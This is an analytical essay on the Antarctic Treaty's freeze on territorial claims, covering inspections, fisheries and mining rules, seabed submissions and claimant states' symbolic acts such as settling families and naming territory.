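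If fear of Moscow had been the main reason for American restraint, the United States might have been expected to claim the large unclaimed sector after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Instead, the Clinton administration reaffirmed the old policy in 1994 and 1996, and the Biden administration did so in 2024. The Cold War therefore explains the treaty's signing better than its later survival.

The preference for open access has lasted longer. American stations have 1,399 beds, more than twice as many as those of second-placed Argentina. Muntean argues that the United States would have to leave the treaty to make a claim, that other countries would then make or reinforce their own, and that Washington would spend more "to obtain fewer rights". He used to handle Antarctic affairs at the State Department, so he is defending a policy he helped to carry out. Still, officials were no more enthusiastic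 when the idea of an American claim came up at a Washington conference in September 2023. When John Negroponte, a former deputy secretary of state, asked what would happen if a president made one, they avoided answering. It would count against this explanation if any great power decided that its own piece of Antarctica was worth more than access to the whole continent.

### Demilitarisation and inspection

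Article I of the treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but it still lets soldiers and military equipment support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, though not nuclear power.

*Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the claimant states insisted on both articles. Because Article IV kept them from enforcing their claims against other parties, they wanted to be sure that nobody would threaten their home territory from land they claimed but could not administer. The two articles' limits on activity helped make the suspension of claims acceptable to them.

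Under Article VII, any Consultative Party may check compliance by appointing its own citizens as observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica. They may inspect all stations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there, and may also observe from the air. Every party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. The United States insisted that each country be able to inspect alone, because it had found multinational inspections difficult during the Korean War.

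*Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes the result as mutual assurance. A government that can inspect a rival's station has less reason to assume the worst about it or to build its own station nearby as a precaution. Cheating also brings little benefit if the other parties are likely to find out before the cheater can use what it has built.

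New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two stations run by its ally, the United States. The United States followed in 1964 and visited two Soviet stations among others. CSIS counts 60 inspections up to February 2020. Twelve countries took part in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. Britain has visited the most sites, 138 in eight inspections. Russia has inspected only jointly with the United States, twice in 2012, and China has carried out two inspections, in 1990 and 2015. In January 2026 an American team visited sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Muntean reports that no inspection has found a breach of Article I.

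That clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were sixty inspections in almost sixty years, about one a year for an entire continent. Press and McGee acknowledge that inspectors have never visited some facilities and usually warn the others in advance for safety reasons. The American team of 2020 gave about 36 hours' notice. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* reports that Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, was not inspected on the ground between 1983 and 2020. Advance notification has worked even less well. Only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties filed an annual report in every one of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and CSIS found that China filed none between 2017 and 2022.

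The freeze seems to have depended more on the ban on military activity than on monitoring of that ban. If close monitoring were essential, gaps this large should have led to visible mistrust over territory, and they have not. The discovery of a long-hidden military installation that had not harmed the freeze would count against the whole explanation, as would the discovery of an open one that the other parties had decided to tolerate.

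### No penalty for waiting

Under Article IV, a government cannot gain title to territory through its activity in Antarctica, so a government with a weak claim no longer has to act before the claim gets weaker, and its rivals do not have to respond.

*Diplomatic culture and institutional design*, a study of sixty years of treaty meetings, summarises rational-choice theorists' version of this argument. Some states wanted recognition of their claims, while others wanted a continent open to all. They would all have ended up worse off if they had pursued these aims separately. On this view, the treaty will last as long as it keeps that problem under control.

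The best evidence for why the freeze has held comes from the years before 1961. The clashes at Hope Bay and Deception Island took place under the naval declaration, which left huts and landing parties with their full legal value as support for territorial claims. The Geophysical Year understanding removed that value, and no clash like the one at Deception Island followed, even though the understanding did not ban bases or provide for inspection.

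In 2004 a deadline from outside the treaty again made waiting risky. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gave states ten years from ratification to submit data on any seabed they claimed beyond 200 nautical miles from their coasts. If Australia left out its Antarctic sector, it might lose rights there, but including it might look like enlarging a claim, which Article IV forbids. According to Tony Press and Bruno Arpi's chapter in *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* (Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas, 2025), Australia submitted the data but asked the reviewing commission not to consider the Antarctic part. Seven states sent formal responses, but none mounted a formal challenge. Australia's request allowed it to meet the deadline without obtaining a ruling that other governments could contest.

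The argument covers only legal advantages, and new stations still bring practical ones. China opened its fifth Antarctic station in February 2024, its third since 2009. If governments raced to occupy land to prepare for the treaty's end, that would show they no longer believed waiting was safe.

### Research and the right to vote

Rival governments could do research in Antarctica without agreeing on who owned it. That research also depends on access to the whole continent. Muntean lists the discovery of the ozone hole and climate records covering hundreds of thousands of years among its results.

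*Diplomatic culture and institutional design* adds a political reason. A state must do substantial research to vote in the meetings, and polar research is expensive, so only states willing to invest heavily have gained a vote. Those that could not afford their own programme had to work with countries already established in Antarctica. This strengthened the leading members, which had the most to lose if the arrangement collapsed.

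It is hard to tell how much of this research governments fund for its results. An American government report of 1996 stated that the country's year-round presence "protects the U.S. position on sovereignty" and gives it a decisive role in the treaty's decisions. If so, the United States does science there partly to maintain a political position, and its interest in that position would explain why it stays. Research also does not easily explain why the 29 parties without a vote remain in the treaty, since they have not qualified for one through research.

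Press and Arpi report that the current American administration has signalled cuts to Antarctic research and logistics, which may provide a clearer test of how much the freeze depends on research. If the United States does much less science there but remains just as committed to Article IV, research will seem less important to the freeze than its supporters believe.

### Article XII and the cost of change

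Under Article XII, the parties can amend the treaty at any time, but an amendment takes effect only once every Consultative Party has agreed to it and ratified it. Parties without a vote then have two years to ratify the amendment, and any party that doesn't is considered to have withdrawn from the treaty.

Since 23 June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any single Consultative Party has also been able to require a conference of all the parties to review how the treaty is working. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, provided that this includes a majority of the Consultative Parties. If all 58 parties attended, 30 votes would be enough, as long as at least 15 came from Consultative Parties. The amendment would still not take effect until every Consultative Party had ratified it.

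If a majority at a conference approves an amendment, but at least one Consultative Party has not ratified it within two years of the United States sending the text to all the parties, any party may give notice that it is leaving, whether it supported or opposed the amendment. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after the United States receives the notice, so the whole process would take more than four years. The treaty contains no other provision for giving notice to leave.

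In the 35 years since 1991, no Consultative Party has called a review conference. (The often-quoted date of 2048 concerns the separate mining ban.) Muntean adds that no country has advocated changing Article IV.

*Diplomatic culture and institutional design* attributes the treaty's endurance mainly to habits that grew up around these rules. Delegates introduce new subjects slowly, prefer uncontroversial ones and agree on vague wording. The study's count of meeting papers from 1961 to 2020 shows that environmental matters and the running of the treaty dominated, while resources came up much less. The parties made large changes only when they thought the whole arrangement was in danger, usually by adding a new agreement rather than changing the original text.

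The voting practice also favours the freeze. Press and Arpi, citing another specialist, define consensus as the absence of formal objection, so one Consultative Party can stop any proposal. They complain that a few countries now use this power constantly. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reports that China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins at the May 2026 meeting, although an overwhelming majority supported it. But when the parties fail to agree, existing rules, including Article IV, stay in place, so a deadlock over new conservation measures does not directly harm the freeze.

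Since 1991, members have been able to request the procedure that could let them leave the treaty, but none has. This suggests that the lack of a way out was not what kept unhappy members in. However, the procedure is so slow that it may discourage governments from trying, so 35 years without a request do not prove that the difficulty of leaving is irrelevant. If a major party left despite these obstacles, or openly defied Article IV, that would show how little the obstacles could prevent.

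### The Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and South Georgia in April 1982, and Britain had retaken both by mid-June. The islands lie north of 60° S, where the Antarctic Treaty area begins. Argentina and Britain had suspended their overlapping claims to land inside that area.

Press and Arpi report that Britain and Argentina kept working together under the treaty during and after the 1982 Falklands War. They took part in the same negotiations on Antarctic minerals, scientific exchanges continued, and neither tried to use its Antarctic claim to gain an advantage in the conflict. The convention on Antarctic marine life took effect that April, while a British task force was sailing south.

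In June 1982, British forces removed the staff of an Argentine station on Southern Thule, in the South Sandwich Islands, less than 100 kilometres north of the treaty area. They left alone the Argentine stations on the Antarctic Peninsula, inside the treaty area, although Britain claimed that land too.

The legal rules explain this difference. Scarce resources cannot, since Southern Thule was as barren as the peninsula. An Argentine station that Britain tolerated north of 60° S could strengthen Argentina's claim, whereas one further south had no legal value and attacking it would have broken the treaty. This fits the view that the freeze holds because activity earns no title, though the ban on military measures must also have influenced Britain.

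The Falklands War was still a limited test of the freeze, because neither Argentina nor Britain had to choose between its commitment to the treaty and something it badly wanted in Antarctica. Argentina wanted the Falklands, and winning a battle on the Antarctic Peninsula would not have helped it keep them.

### Resilient, or never seriously tested?

Press and Arpi argue that the treaty system can absorb shocks, citing the Falklands War, the Australian seabed submission and the failure of a minerals agreement. Australia and France rejected the minerals convention, which all the Consultative Parties had accepted in 1988, and in less than two years the parties negotiated the protocol that banned mining. Press and Arpi also doubt that governments could agree on rules this strict today, which they consider a good reason to keep the existing ones.

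They do not assume that the system is safe. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put two Consultative Parties at war and led to the first diplomatic walkouts at the treaty's meetings. Still, all 29 Consultative Parties, including Russia and Ukraine, took part in the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima.

One objection is that none of these episodes put much strain on Article IV. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Antarctic affairs as mostly low key since the reforms of the 1990s. A serious test would involve a state that had the means to take part of Antarctica and wanted it enough to give up everything else it gains from the treaty. Nobody was ready to open a mine in 1989. In 2004 Australia was trying to preserve a legal position and chose the least provocative way to do so.

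This reply is persuasive about high-stakes disputes, but the freeze did more to calm low-stakes ones than it suggests. In the early 1950s, a hut or a landing party was enough to provoke gunfire and arrests. Since 1961, rival governments have built and run dozens of stations on land that others claim, and any of these could have caused the same trouble under the old rules. The record is therefore good evidence that a freeze can end quarrels over what counts as proof of ownership, but much weaker evidence about quarrels over something a state wants for its own sake.

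### How much each condition explains

The six conditions become easier to rank when the Antarctic Treaty is set beside the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Could activity support a claim? | Limits on military activity | Anything worth extracting from the land? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard agreement, 1872 | No | None | Coal, from about 1900 | Companies disputed land; Norway later gained sovereignty |
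| Naval declaration, from 1949 | Yes, until the Geophysical Year | Warships only | No | Shots at Hope Bay, arrests on Deception Island |
| Geophysical Year understanding, 1957–58 | No | Warships only | No | More than fifty stations, no armed clash |
| Antarctic Treaty, since 1961 | No | Ban on military measures, with inspection | Not at a realistic cost | No armed clash over territory |

Four cases are a small sample, and the Geophysical Year lasted only eighteen months. Even so, the rule that a state's activity in Antarctica gives it no title to territory best explains why the freeze has held. The rule's introduction coincided with the end of the clashes over huts and landings, and it explains why Britain treated Argentine stations north and south of 60° S differently in 1982.

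The second most important reason is the lack of anything worth extracting. This lack did not prevent conflict before the treaty, but the Svalbard agreement ran into trouble once there was something worth extracting there, and no mineral discovery has yet tested the Antarctic freeze in the same way. The third reason is the superpowers' preference for an open continent. This preference made the treaty possible, and on the American side it explains why the United States, the country best able to make a new claim, has never made one.

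Demilitarisation is the next most important reason, though inspection contributes less than the ban on military activity. The claimants would not have signed without the ban, but the International Geophysical Year had passed peacefully without one. Scientific work helps explain why so many governments remain active in Antarctica, but it is a weaker explanation for why they leave the ownership question alone. The amendment procedure explains the least, because no government has yet tried to change Article IV.

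## What happened when frozen territory came to look valuable?

The Antarctic Treaty has no rule on who may fish or mine in Antarctica. That mattered little in 1959, but by the 1970s both activities looked possible, and Article IV could not settle the arguments that followed. The article stops a state from using its activities as evidence of ownership, but fish and oil are just as valuable to a state when taking them does not strengthen its claim.

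When Antarctica's resources came to look valuable, governments shared the fish, banned mining after a plan to share the minerals failed, and left rights to the seabed ambiguous.

### Fish and krill

By the 1970s, large freezer trawlers could fish the Southern Ocean far from any port, and coastal states were extending their control over fishing to 200 nautical miles from shore. If the claimant states had done the same off Antarctica, foreign crews would have had to obey governments whose claims their own governments rejected. The Consultative Parties called for negotiations in 1977, and in May 1980 a conference adopted the Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR).

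Under CCAMLR, a commission sets catch limits by consensus. Members' ships may fish within those limits whether or not their governments claim any of the nearby coast. The commission's authority was still a difficulty in waters off a claimed coast, because a claimant might say that only it could make the rules there.

Article IV of the CAMLR Convention repeats most of the Antarctic Treaty's Article IV and adds a clause about the sea. According to CCAMLR's *The Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CAMLR Convention)*, nothing in the agreement prejudices any right, claim or basis of claim "to exercise coastal state jurisdiction" within the convention's area. That area extends north of 60° S, to where cold Antarctic water meets warmer water. The clause does not specify which coasts it refers to, and the area includes both the continent's disputed coast and islands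 such as Kerguelen, which everyone accepts as French.

Australia can read the clause as protecting its rights off both its islands and its Antarctic sector. The United States can reply that nobody owns the Antarctic coast, so there is no coastal state there and the clause protects only the owners of the islands. The drafting history gives the American reading some support. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Conservation at CCAMLR*, the negotiators' original guidelines protected coastal state jurisdiction only in waters north of 60° S. The final text has no such limit, so the claimants can read it more broadly.

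For example, a Norwegian ship catching krill off the Australian sector has to respect the commission's catch limit. Australia can regard the limit as a rule it agreed to for its own waters, while a country that rejects Australia's claim can regard it as an agreed rule for the high seas. The two countries don't have to agree on which view is right as long as both accept the limit.

France already controlled fishing around Kerguelen and the Crozet Islands, and it had no reason to hand that control to a commission in which any member could block a decision. On 19 May 1980 the chairman of the conference read out a statement on these waters (Miller 2015, *CCAMLR Conservation Measures*). Under the statement, France can either let a conservation measure apply there or exclude the waters from it and make its own rules.

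The chairman's statement also covers other islands where all members recognise that state sovereignty exists. This wording does not require members to agree on which state is sovereign, so Britain can argue that it covers South Georgia, since Britain and Argentina agree that the island belongs to one of them. Argentina rejects that argument, and the formula works smoothly only where nobody disputes who owns the island.

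CCAMLR has kept fishing from reopening the territorial dispute, but its consensus rule has made new conservation measures hard to pass. Walters (2026) reports in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* that China and Russia have blocked most proposed marine reserves for about 15 years.

### The minerals convention of 1988

Minerals are harder to share than fish. Trawlers from several countries can work the same sea under one catch limit, but a mining company needs secure control of a particular deposit for decades. Some authority has to grant that control, supervise the company and collect the revenue. On land, that authority is normally the state that owns the territory.

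According to *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activity* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), the Consultative Parties worried in the 1970s that a major mineral discovery could break up the treaty system if it came before they had agreed on rules. After six years of negotiations, they adopted a minerals convention, CRAMRA, in Wellington on 2 June 1988. Unlike CCAMLR, which lets ships fish unless the fisheries commission forbids it, CRAMRA barred anyone from exploring for minerals in detail or extracting them without specific permission.

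Under the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a company sponsored by a member government could prospect without permission from the new institutions, but prospecting gave it no right to anything it found. This extended the logic of Article IV from states and territory to companies and minerals. A commission that included all the Consultative Parties would then decide by consensus whether to open an area for exploration and possible mining, so a single objection would keep it closed.

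If the commission opened an area, a committee of ten states would manage it. Four would be claimants, including every state that claimed the area. The other six would be states without claims, always including the United States and the Soviet Union because each asserted a basis of claim. A mining plan would need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the claimants and a majority of the others. With all ten voting, that would mean at least seven votes in favour, with at least three from claimants and four from the rest. Two claimants or three of the other states could therefore block a plan.

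These rules gave Australia, for example, a guaranteed seat on any committee for its sector and influence over which other claimants would join the committee. It could also argue for special treatment in the distribution of surplus revenue. The Office of Technology Assessment called CRAMRA the first Antarctic agreement to give claimants any special rights as claimants. In return, claimants would have given up any prospect of exclusive rights to the minerals in their sectors. Article 9 of the convention stated that none of this affected anyone's legal position on sovereignty.

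CRAMRA was a serious attempt to suspend claims and divide control at the same time. But it had to treat claimants differently from everyone else without conceding that their claims were valid, and it had to do so before anyone knew whether Antarctica contained a deposit worth mining.

### Why Australia and France refused

CRAMRA could take effect only if 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that had adopted it ratified it. The 16 had to include all seven claimants, the United States and the Soviet Union. Any claimant could therefore block it, and on 22 May 1989 Australia announced that it would not sign.

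Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, said that his government was completely opposed to mining in Antarctica. Opening any area under the mining convention required consensus, so Australia could apparently have joined and then vetoed every proposal. In *Transcript of Joint News Conference* (Hawke, 1989), Hawke and his foreign minister, Gareth Evans, explained why they had rejected that option. Australia would have had to declare, on signing, that it would always use its veto to prevent mining. Evans thought that such a reservation would contradict the convention's basic idea of assessing each proposal before deciding on it, and that other governments would not accept it.

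Some Australians also objected to CRAMRA on grounds of sovereignty. Paul Keating, the treasurer, had said that it would undermine the country's claim and deny it royalties, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates `Wilderness' Status for Antarctica*. This was probably not Hawke's main concern. At the same news conference he said Australia could not seek World Heritage status for the area because "no-one's got sovereignty there", even though Australia itself claimed part of it. But a ban suited Keating's purpose as well as Hawke's, because although Australia would earn no royalties from its sector, no international committee would license others to mine there.

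Domestic politics also weighed against mining. An oil tanker had recently caused a disastrous spill in Alaska, and independent environmentalists had just won the balance of power in the parliament of the Australian state of Tasmania. In France, polls suggested that up to 17 per cent of voters would support the Greens in the European elections that June. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, had expressed reservations about CRAMRA on television in April. Hawke (1990) recalled in *Statement by the Prime Minister Antarctic Policy* that in August he and Rocard had proposed banning mining and making Antarctica a permanent nature reserve.

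CRAMRA's supporters argued that mining would come eventually and that strict rules were safer than none. At the time, only a voluntary moratorium prevented mining. Evans accepted that the convention was better than no protection, so Australia was taking a risk by rejecting it. The British government told Parliament in July 1989 that it still intended to ratify (Hansard, 1989). But New Zealand, where governments had adopted the convention, set ratification aside in February 1990, a decision that Hawke (1990) welcomed. Nineteen states signed CRAMRA but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

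### The mining ban and the year 2048

The parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and it took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), bans mining activity and sets no end date: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

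Many accounts state that the mining ban expires in 2048, and some that correct this error wrongly suggest that the parties must review the ban that year. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* rejects both claims. Under Article 25, any Consultative Party may request a conference to review the protocol from 14 January 2048, 50 years after it entered into force. If none does, there will be no conference. With or without one, the ban will continue unless the parties agree to change it.

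The parties could change the mining ban before 2048, because Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol allows amendments at any time if every Consultative Party agrees. Twenty-six states were Consultative Parties when they adopted the protocol in 1991, and there are now 29.

| Requirement for lifting the ban | Amendment at any time | Review conference, available from 14 January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to adopt the change | All 29 Consultative Parties | A majority of the protocol's parties, including at least 20 of the 26 |
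| Ratification | All 29 Consultative Parties | Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 |
| Binding rules to govern mining | Required | Required |
| If ratification stalls | No right for a Consultative Party to leave | After three years, any party may give two years' notice that it is leaving |

The requirement that all 26 ratify matters more than the three-quarters majority. Three-quarters of the 29 Consultative Parties is 22, so ratification by the original 26 already meets that threshold. The three-quarters requirement would make a difference only if the number of Consultative Parties rose above 34. Each of the 26, which include all seven claimants, the United States, Russia and China, will therefore still be able to keep the ban in force after 2048 by refusing to ratify. Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which gained their votes later, will lose that power.

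The new right to leave is a larger change, but one country cannot create it alone. A review conference must first adopt an amendment to Article 7, which requires at least 20 of the 26 to vote for mining, and the amendment must then fail to take effect for three years. Even if a conference adopted one early in 2048, no party could be out of the protocol until 2053.

Article 25 also ties the ban to the territorial dispute. The ban continues unless binding rules are in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Those rules must "fully safeguard the interests" of all the states that Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty protects, claimants and non-claimants alike. Lifting the ban therefore requires first solving the problem that CRAMRA tried to solve. The parties cannot leave that problem to judges, because Article 20 bars courts and tribunals acting under the protocol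 from ruling on matters covered by Article IV.

A country that left the protocol could mine without breaking the ban. But it would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, so the mine would give it no title to the land and no recognised right to keep a rival out. Few companies would want to invest on those terms. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly observed in 1989 that businesses were better off with a minerals agreement than without one.

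The governments have repeatedly reaffirmed the mining ban. They adopted a resolution supporting it in 2016, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016). In 2023 they also warned, in the Helsinki Declaration, against the belief that the ban expires in 2048, as Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* reported. Neither document is binding, and Daily Maverick cautioned that the ban is not immune to political pressure. Still, that pressure would have to work on many governments at once. It is unclear how they would behave if someone found a deposit clearly worth mining, which nobody has yet done.

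### Claims to the seabed

The law of the sea gives a coastal state rights to the minerals in its continental shelf, the seabed that extends from its land. A United Nations commission of scientists reviews the data that states submit on shelves extending beyond 200 nautical miles and recommends where their outer limits should be.

In 2004, Australia asked the commission to ignore its Antarctic data, but only "for the time being", as quoted in the Australian Naval Institute's *Has Australia’s Antarctic Shelf claim been shelved forever?*. The commission agreed, and Norway made a similar request for Queen Maud Land in 2009. Argentina included its Antarctic sector in its submission that year without asking the commission to wait, but other governments objected and the commission did not examine that part. Britain, France and New Zealand left Antarctica out of their submissions and reserved the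 right to add it later.

Chile followed Australia's example more recently. On 28 February 2022 it submitted data on the seabed west of its Antarctic sector, according to the United Nations' *Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*. Two months earlier, President Sebastián Piñera had presented the submission to Chileans as a milestone in the exercise of their sovereignty, according to the Chilean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Piñera joined by Foreign Minister Allamand announce presentation* (2021). But Chile asked the commission to take no action for the time being, and Argentina noted that request in its reply.

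The United Kingdom replied that it did not recognise Chile's claim or any seabed rights based on it, after first recalling the importance of the Antarctic system and the law of the sea "working in harmony". Australia had used the same phrase when it submitted its own data, in the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Note No. 89/2004* (2004). Australia used the phrase to protect its own claim and the United Kingdom used it to reject Chile's, much as they can both rely on Article IV.

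As with Australia's 200-mile zone, whether the submissions enlarged any claim depends on whether such rights come automatically with the land. If they do, a state that makes a submission is only measuring a shelf it already had. The opposing argument is that modern rules allow a much larger and more precisely defined shelf than the law did when Article IV took effect, so a claimant that relies on them is asserting more than it could have then.

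Nobody has decided between these views, and the procedure has made it unnecessary to do so. The commission can advise on the outer limits of a continental shelf but not on who owns the coast. Under the law of the sea, an outer limit becomes final and binding only if the state sets it on the basis of the commission's recommendations. Australia, Norway and Chile asked the commission not to make any, so they kept their data on file without obtaining a limit that others would have to accept. The better conclusion is that they preserved an argument without enlarging their claims in any way that binds other countries.

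The clearest practical gain came from undisputed territory. In 2008 the commission confirmed Australia's limits elsewhere, covering 2.56 million square kilometres of seabed. Some of this shelf extends from Australian islands north of 60° S into the treaty area. In *Australia's extended continental shelf*, Hemmings and Stephens (2009) called this part a "sizeable new area of Antarctic seabed" and discussed how Australia should manage it consistently with the treaty system, including any search for valuable organisms. Australia does not need its suspended claim to justify rights over this area, because rights that start outside the treaty area can extend into it. The boundary of the treaty's compromise is therefore less clear than the 60° S line suggests.

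Ambiguity was easier to tolerate because a ban on mining had taken effect in 1998, before any of these submissions. A state that proved its rights to the Antarctic seabed would still have no right to extract oil from it.

### Russian surveys for oil and gas

In February 2020 the Russian state company Rosgeo (2020) announced that its ship, the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, had completed a survey of the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off the part of Antarctica that Norway claims. The crew had used sound waves to map the rock below the seabed. The company said the survey was meant to study the geology of the Antarctic shelf and assess its oil and gas prospects.

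The survey became a political issue in Britain in May 2024, when a parliamentary committee questioned ministers about it. Newspapers reported that Russia had found 511 billion barrels of oil, and some placed the discovery in British-claimed territory. MercoPress (2024) reported evidence to the committee that Russia has surveyed Weddell Sea waters off the British claim since 2011. But the figure comes from Rosgeo's 2020 statement, as S&P Global pointed out, and the work it described was mainly on the side of Antarctica facing the Indian Ocean.

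Rosgeo had estimated, not discovered, about 70 billion tonnes of "potential" hydrocarbons in the rock basins it had mapped, and it had not shown that anyone could recover them. A 1992 study by John Kingston of the US Geological Survey estimated that all of Antarctica held about 19 billion barrels of recoverable oil, of which only 6 billion were likely to be in fields large enough to be commercial, according to S&P Global (2020). The two estimates measure different things, but comparing them shows that the larger one is a poor guide to how much oil could be extracted profitably.

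Article 7 permits scientific research, so whether the surveys broke the ban depends on their purpose. That purpose is hard to tell from the methods, because geologists studying the continent's history and companies looking for oil can use almost the same equipment. Governments discussing minerals before the ban recognised this problem and distinguished research by requiring countries to announce it in advance and make the results freely available.

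The British Foreign Office noted that Russia had repeatedly assured the treaty meetings that its work was scientific. OGV Energy (2024) reported that Klaus Dodds, a British professor of geopolitics, instead saw the surveys as preparation for extracting resources. Rosgeo's own description of its aims supports Dodds's view of the motive for the 2020 survey. It does not show that Russia has decided to drill, and assessing oil prospects can also produce ordinary geological knowledge. The United States sanctioned the ship in February 2024, but no treaty body has ruled that the surveys violated the protocol.

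CRAMRA would have allowed open prospecting, subject to notification and inspection, whereas the ban gives governments a reason to describe any search for oil as science. Russia's surveys can give it a better idea of where to look if the ban ever ends, knowledge it would keep despite Article IV and Article 7, though they earn it neither territory nor a right to the oil.

### Why suspending claims was not enough

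Article IV has survived the pressure from fish, minerals and the seabed with the help of separate rules on their use, which governments either already had or added. Catch limits apply to fish, and a ban on mining also covers the seabed. Suspending claims had not addressed the value of the resources, so these rules did.

This does not prove the freeze would have collapsed without them. Ships were already fishing in the Southern Ocean before CCAMLR took effect, and no government responded by claiming new territory. Mining is a more serious problem because it requires exclusive control of a site. There was no system for allocating mining rights on Svalbard when prospectors found coal there, whereas governments agreed on a rule for Antarctica before anyone had a mine to defend.

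A ban was easier to accept in 1991 because no government had to close a working mine or give up a proven oilfield. It also spared governments from deciding how much a disputed claim should count when dividing the proceeds. Six years of negotiation had produced an answer to that question in CRAMRA, but Australia rejected it less than a year later. Any future proposal to mine Antarctica would reopen the question, and governments might by then know exactly what they stood to lose.

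## What do states do to protect their claims while the freeze lasts?

Every year Argentina sends a new group of families to live at Esperanza, its base on Hope Bay, where Argentines fired warning shots over a British party in 1952. *Base Esperanza, la colonia humana más austral del planeta* (de Diego Cerezo, 2026) says Argentina uses these families to reaffirm its presence in Antarctica. Yet under Article IV, nothing done at Esperanza since June 1961 can support a claim. Other claimant states also spend money and effort on acts that give them no title.

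### Families, names and laws

In late 1977 Argentina flew the pregnant wife of an army officer to Esperanza. On 7 January 1978 she gave birth to Emilio Palma, the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. In 1984 Chile opened a settlement, Villa Las Estrellas, on King George Island, where a Chilean mother gave birth the same year. The village has had a school, a bank and a post office.

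Schools and birth certificates are the sort of evidence courts look for in territorial disputes. In November 1953, nine months after the arrests on Deception Island, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel that France also claimed. The judges relied heavily on evidence of routine local government by Jersey, which had held inquests on the islets, taxed houses there and registered property sales. A government that wanted to build a similar case in Antarctica would send families to live there and keep good records of their births and schooling.

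States also protect their claims through less expensive acts. Argentina treats its sector as part of its southernmost province and lets staff at its bases vote there in national elections. Since 2010 Argentine law has required schools to use a map that shows the sector at the same scale as the rest of the country. Australia, Britain, France and New Zealand all issue stamps for their own sectors. In 2012 Britain gave the name Queen Elizabeth Land to about 437,000 square kilometres of its claim, an area nearly twice the size of the United Kingdom. Argentina, which claims most of the same land, protested.

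Norway keeps its claim visible mainly through law, language and official visits. The Norwegian Government's *Legislation* explains that a 1930 act governs its two Antarctic dependencies, Queen Maud Land and Peter I Island, and that place names there are always in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. In February 2015 King Harald spent three days in Queen Maud Land, which the Norwegian Royal Court's *The King in the Antarctic* (2015) called "a Norwegian dependency". But Norway has not set up territorial waters or an exclusive economic zone off its Antarctic coast, according to the Norwegian Government's *International legal framework*, although it believes its claim automatically gives it the right to both.

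Claimants also tend to build their research stations inside their own sectors. On the Antarctic Peninsula, Argentina, Chile and Britain therefore each run stations on land that the other two also claim, and none of them can do much to stop the others. The Lowy Institute's *Eyes on the Prize* notes that Australia cannot stop others from building in its sector either.

### Insurance against the end of the treaty

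If the treaty ended, occupation would again count towards a claim, and a government might have very little time to act, as Norway found in 1939. The Norwegian Government's *Norway's history in the Antarctic* recounts that Germany sent a secret expedition south on 17 December 1938. Adolf Hoel, a Norwegian polar researcher, heard about it and concluded that the Germans meant to claim the coast that Norway was planning to annex. Norway proclaimed its sovereignty on 14 January 1939, four weeks after the expedition left.

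Norway could move so quickly because Lars Christensen, a whaling-ship owner, had already paid for expeditions that mapped the coast between 1926 and 1937, and Norwegian diplomats had been discussing a claim with Britain since 1934. Germany announced its own sector inside the Norwegian one that August, but did not raise the claim again after the war.

The same Norwegian history describes how Norway used science to protect its claim. Around 1948, officials in Oslo discussed how to respond if other countries made new claims in Antarctica. The prevailing view was that Norway should strengthen its position through research, which led to the Maudheim expedition of 1949–52. Under Article IV, such an expedition can no longer strengthen a claim legally, but it still produces maps and trained people.

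A claimant can treat this spending as insurance, because its government will already be on the site if the treaty fails. If the treaty lasts, the money spent running the base will have bought only research. Each claimant might prefer that nobody spent this money, but one that stopped alone would lose its presence while its rivals kept theirs.

This reasoning justifies building an airstrip much better than it justifies issuing a birth certificate. Whatever its legal history, an airstrip would be useful as soon as the treaty ended. School registers and civil records would matter only if Bernhardt was right that acts completed under the treaty can support a claim once it ends. Governments may be keeping these records in case he was right.

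The insurance argument also explains why governments protest at each other's gestures. It is unclear whether Article IV protects a government that stays silent, and sending a protest note takes almost no effort, so a foreign ministry has little reason to risk silence.

### Norway and the South Pole

The 1939 decree claimed a stretch of coast, "including the land inland from this shore and the ocean abutting it", but left the southern edge of Queen Maud Land undefined. Norway chose this wording because it had long rejected dividing the polar regions into sectors, and did not want to rely on a sector in the south while opposing them in the Arctic.

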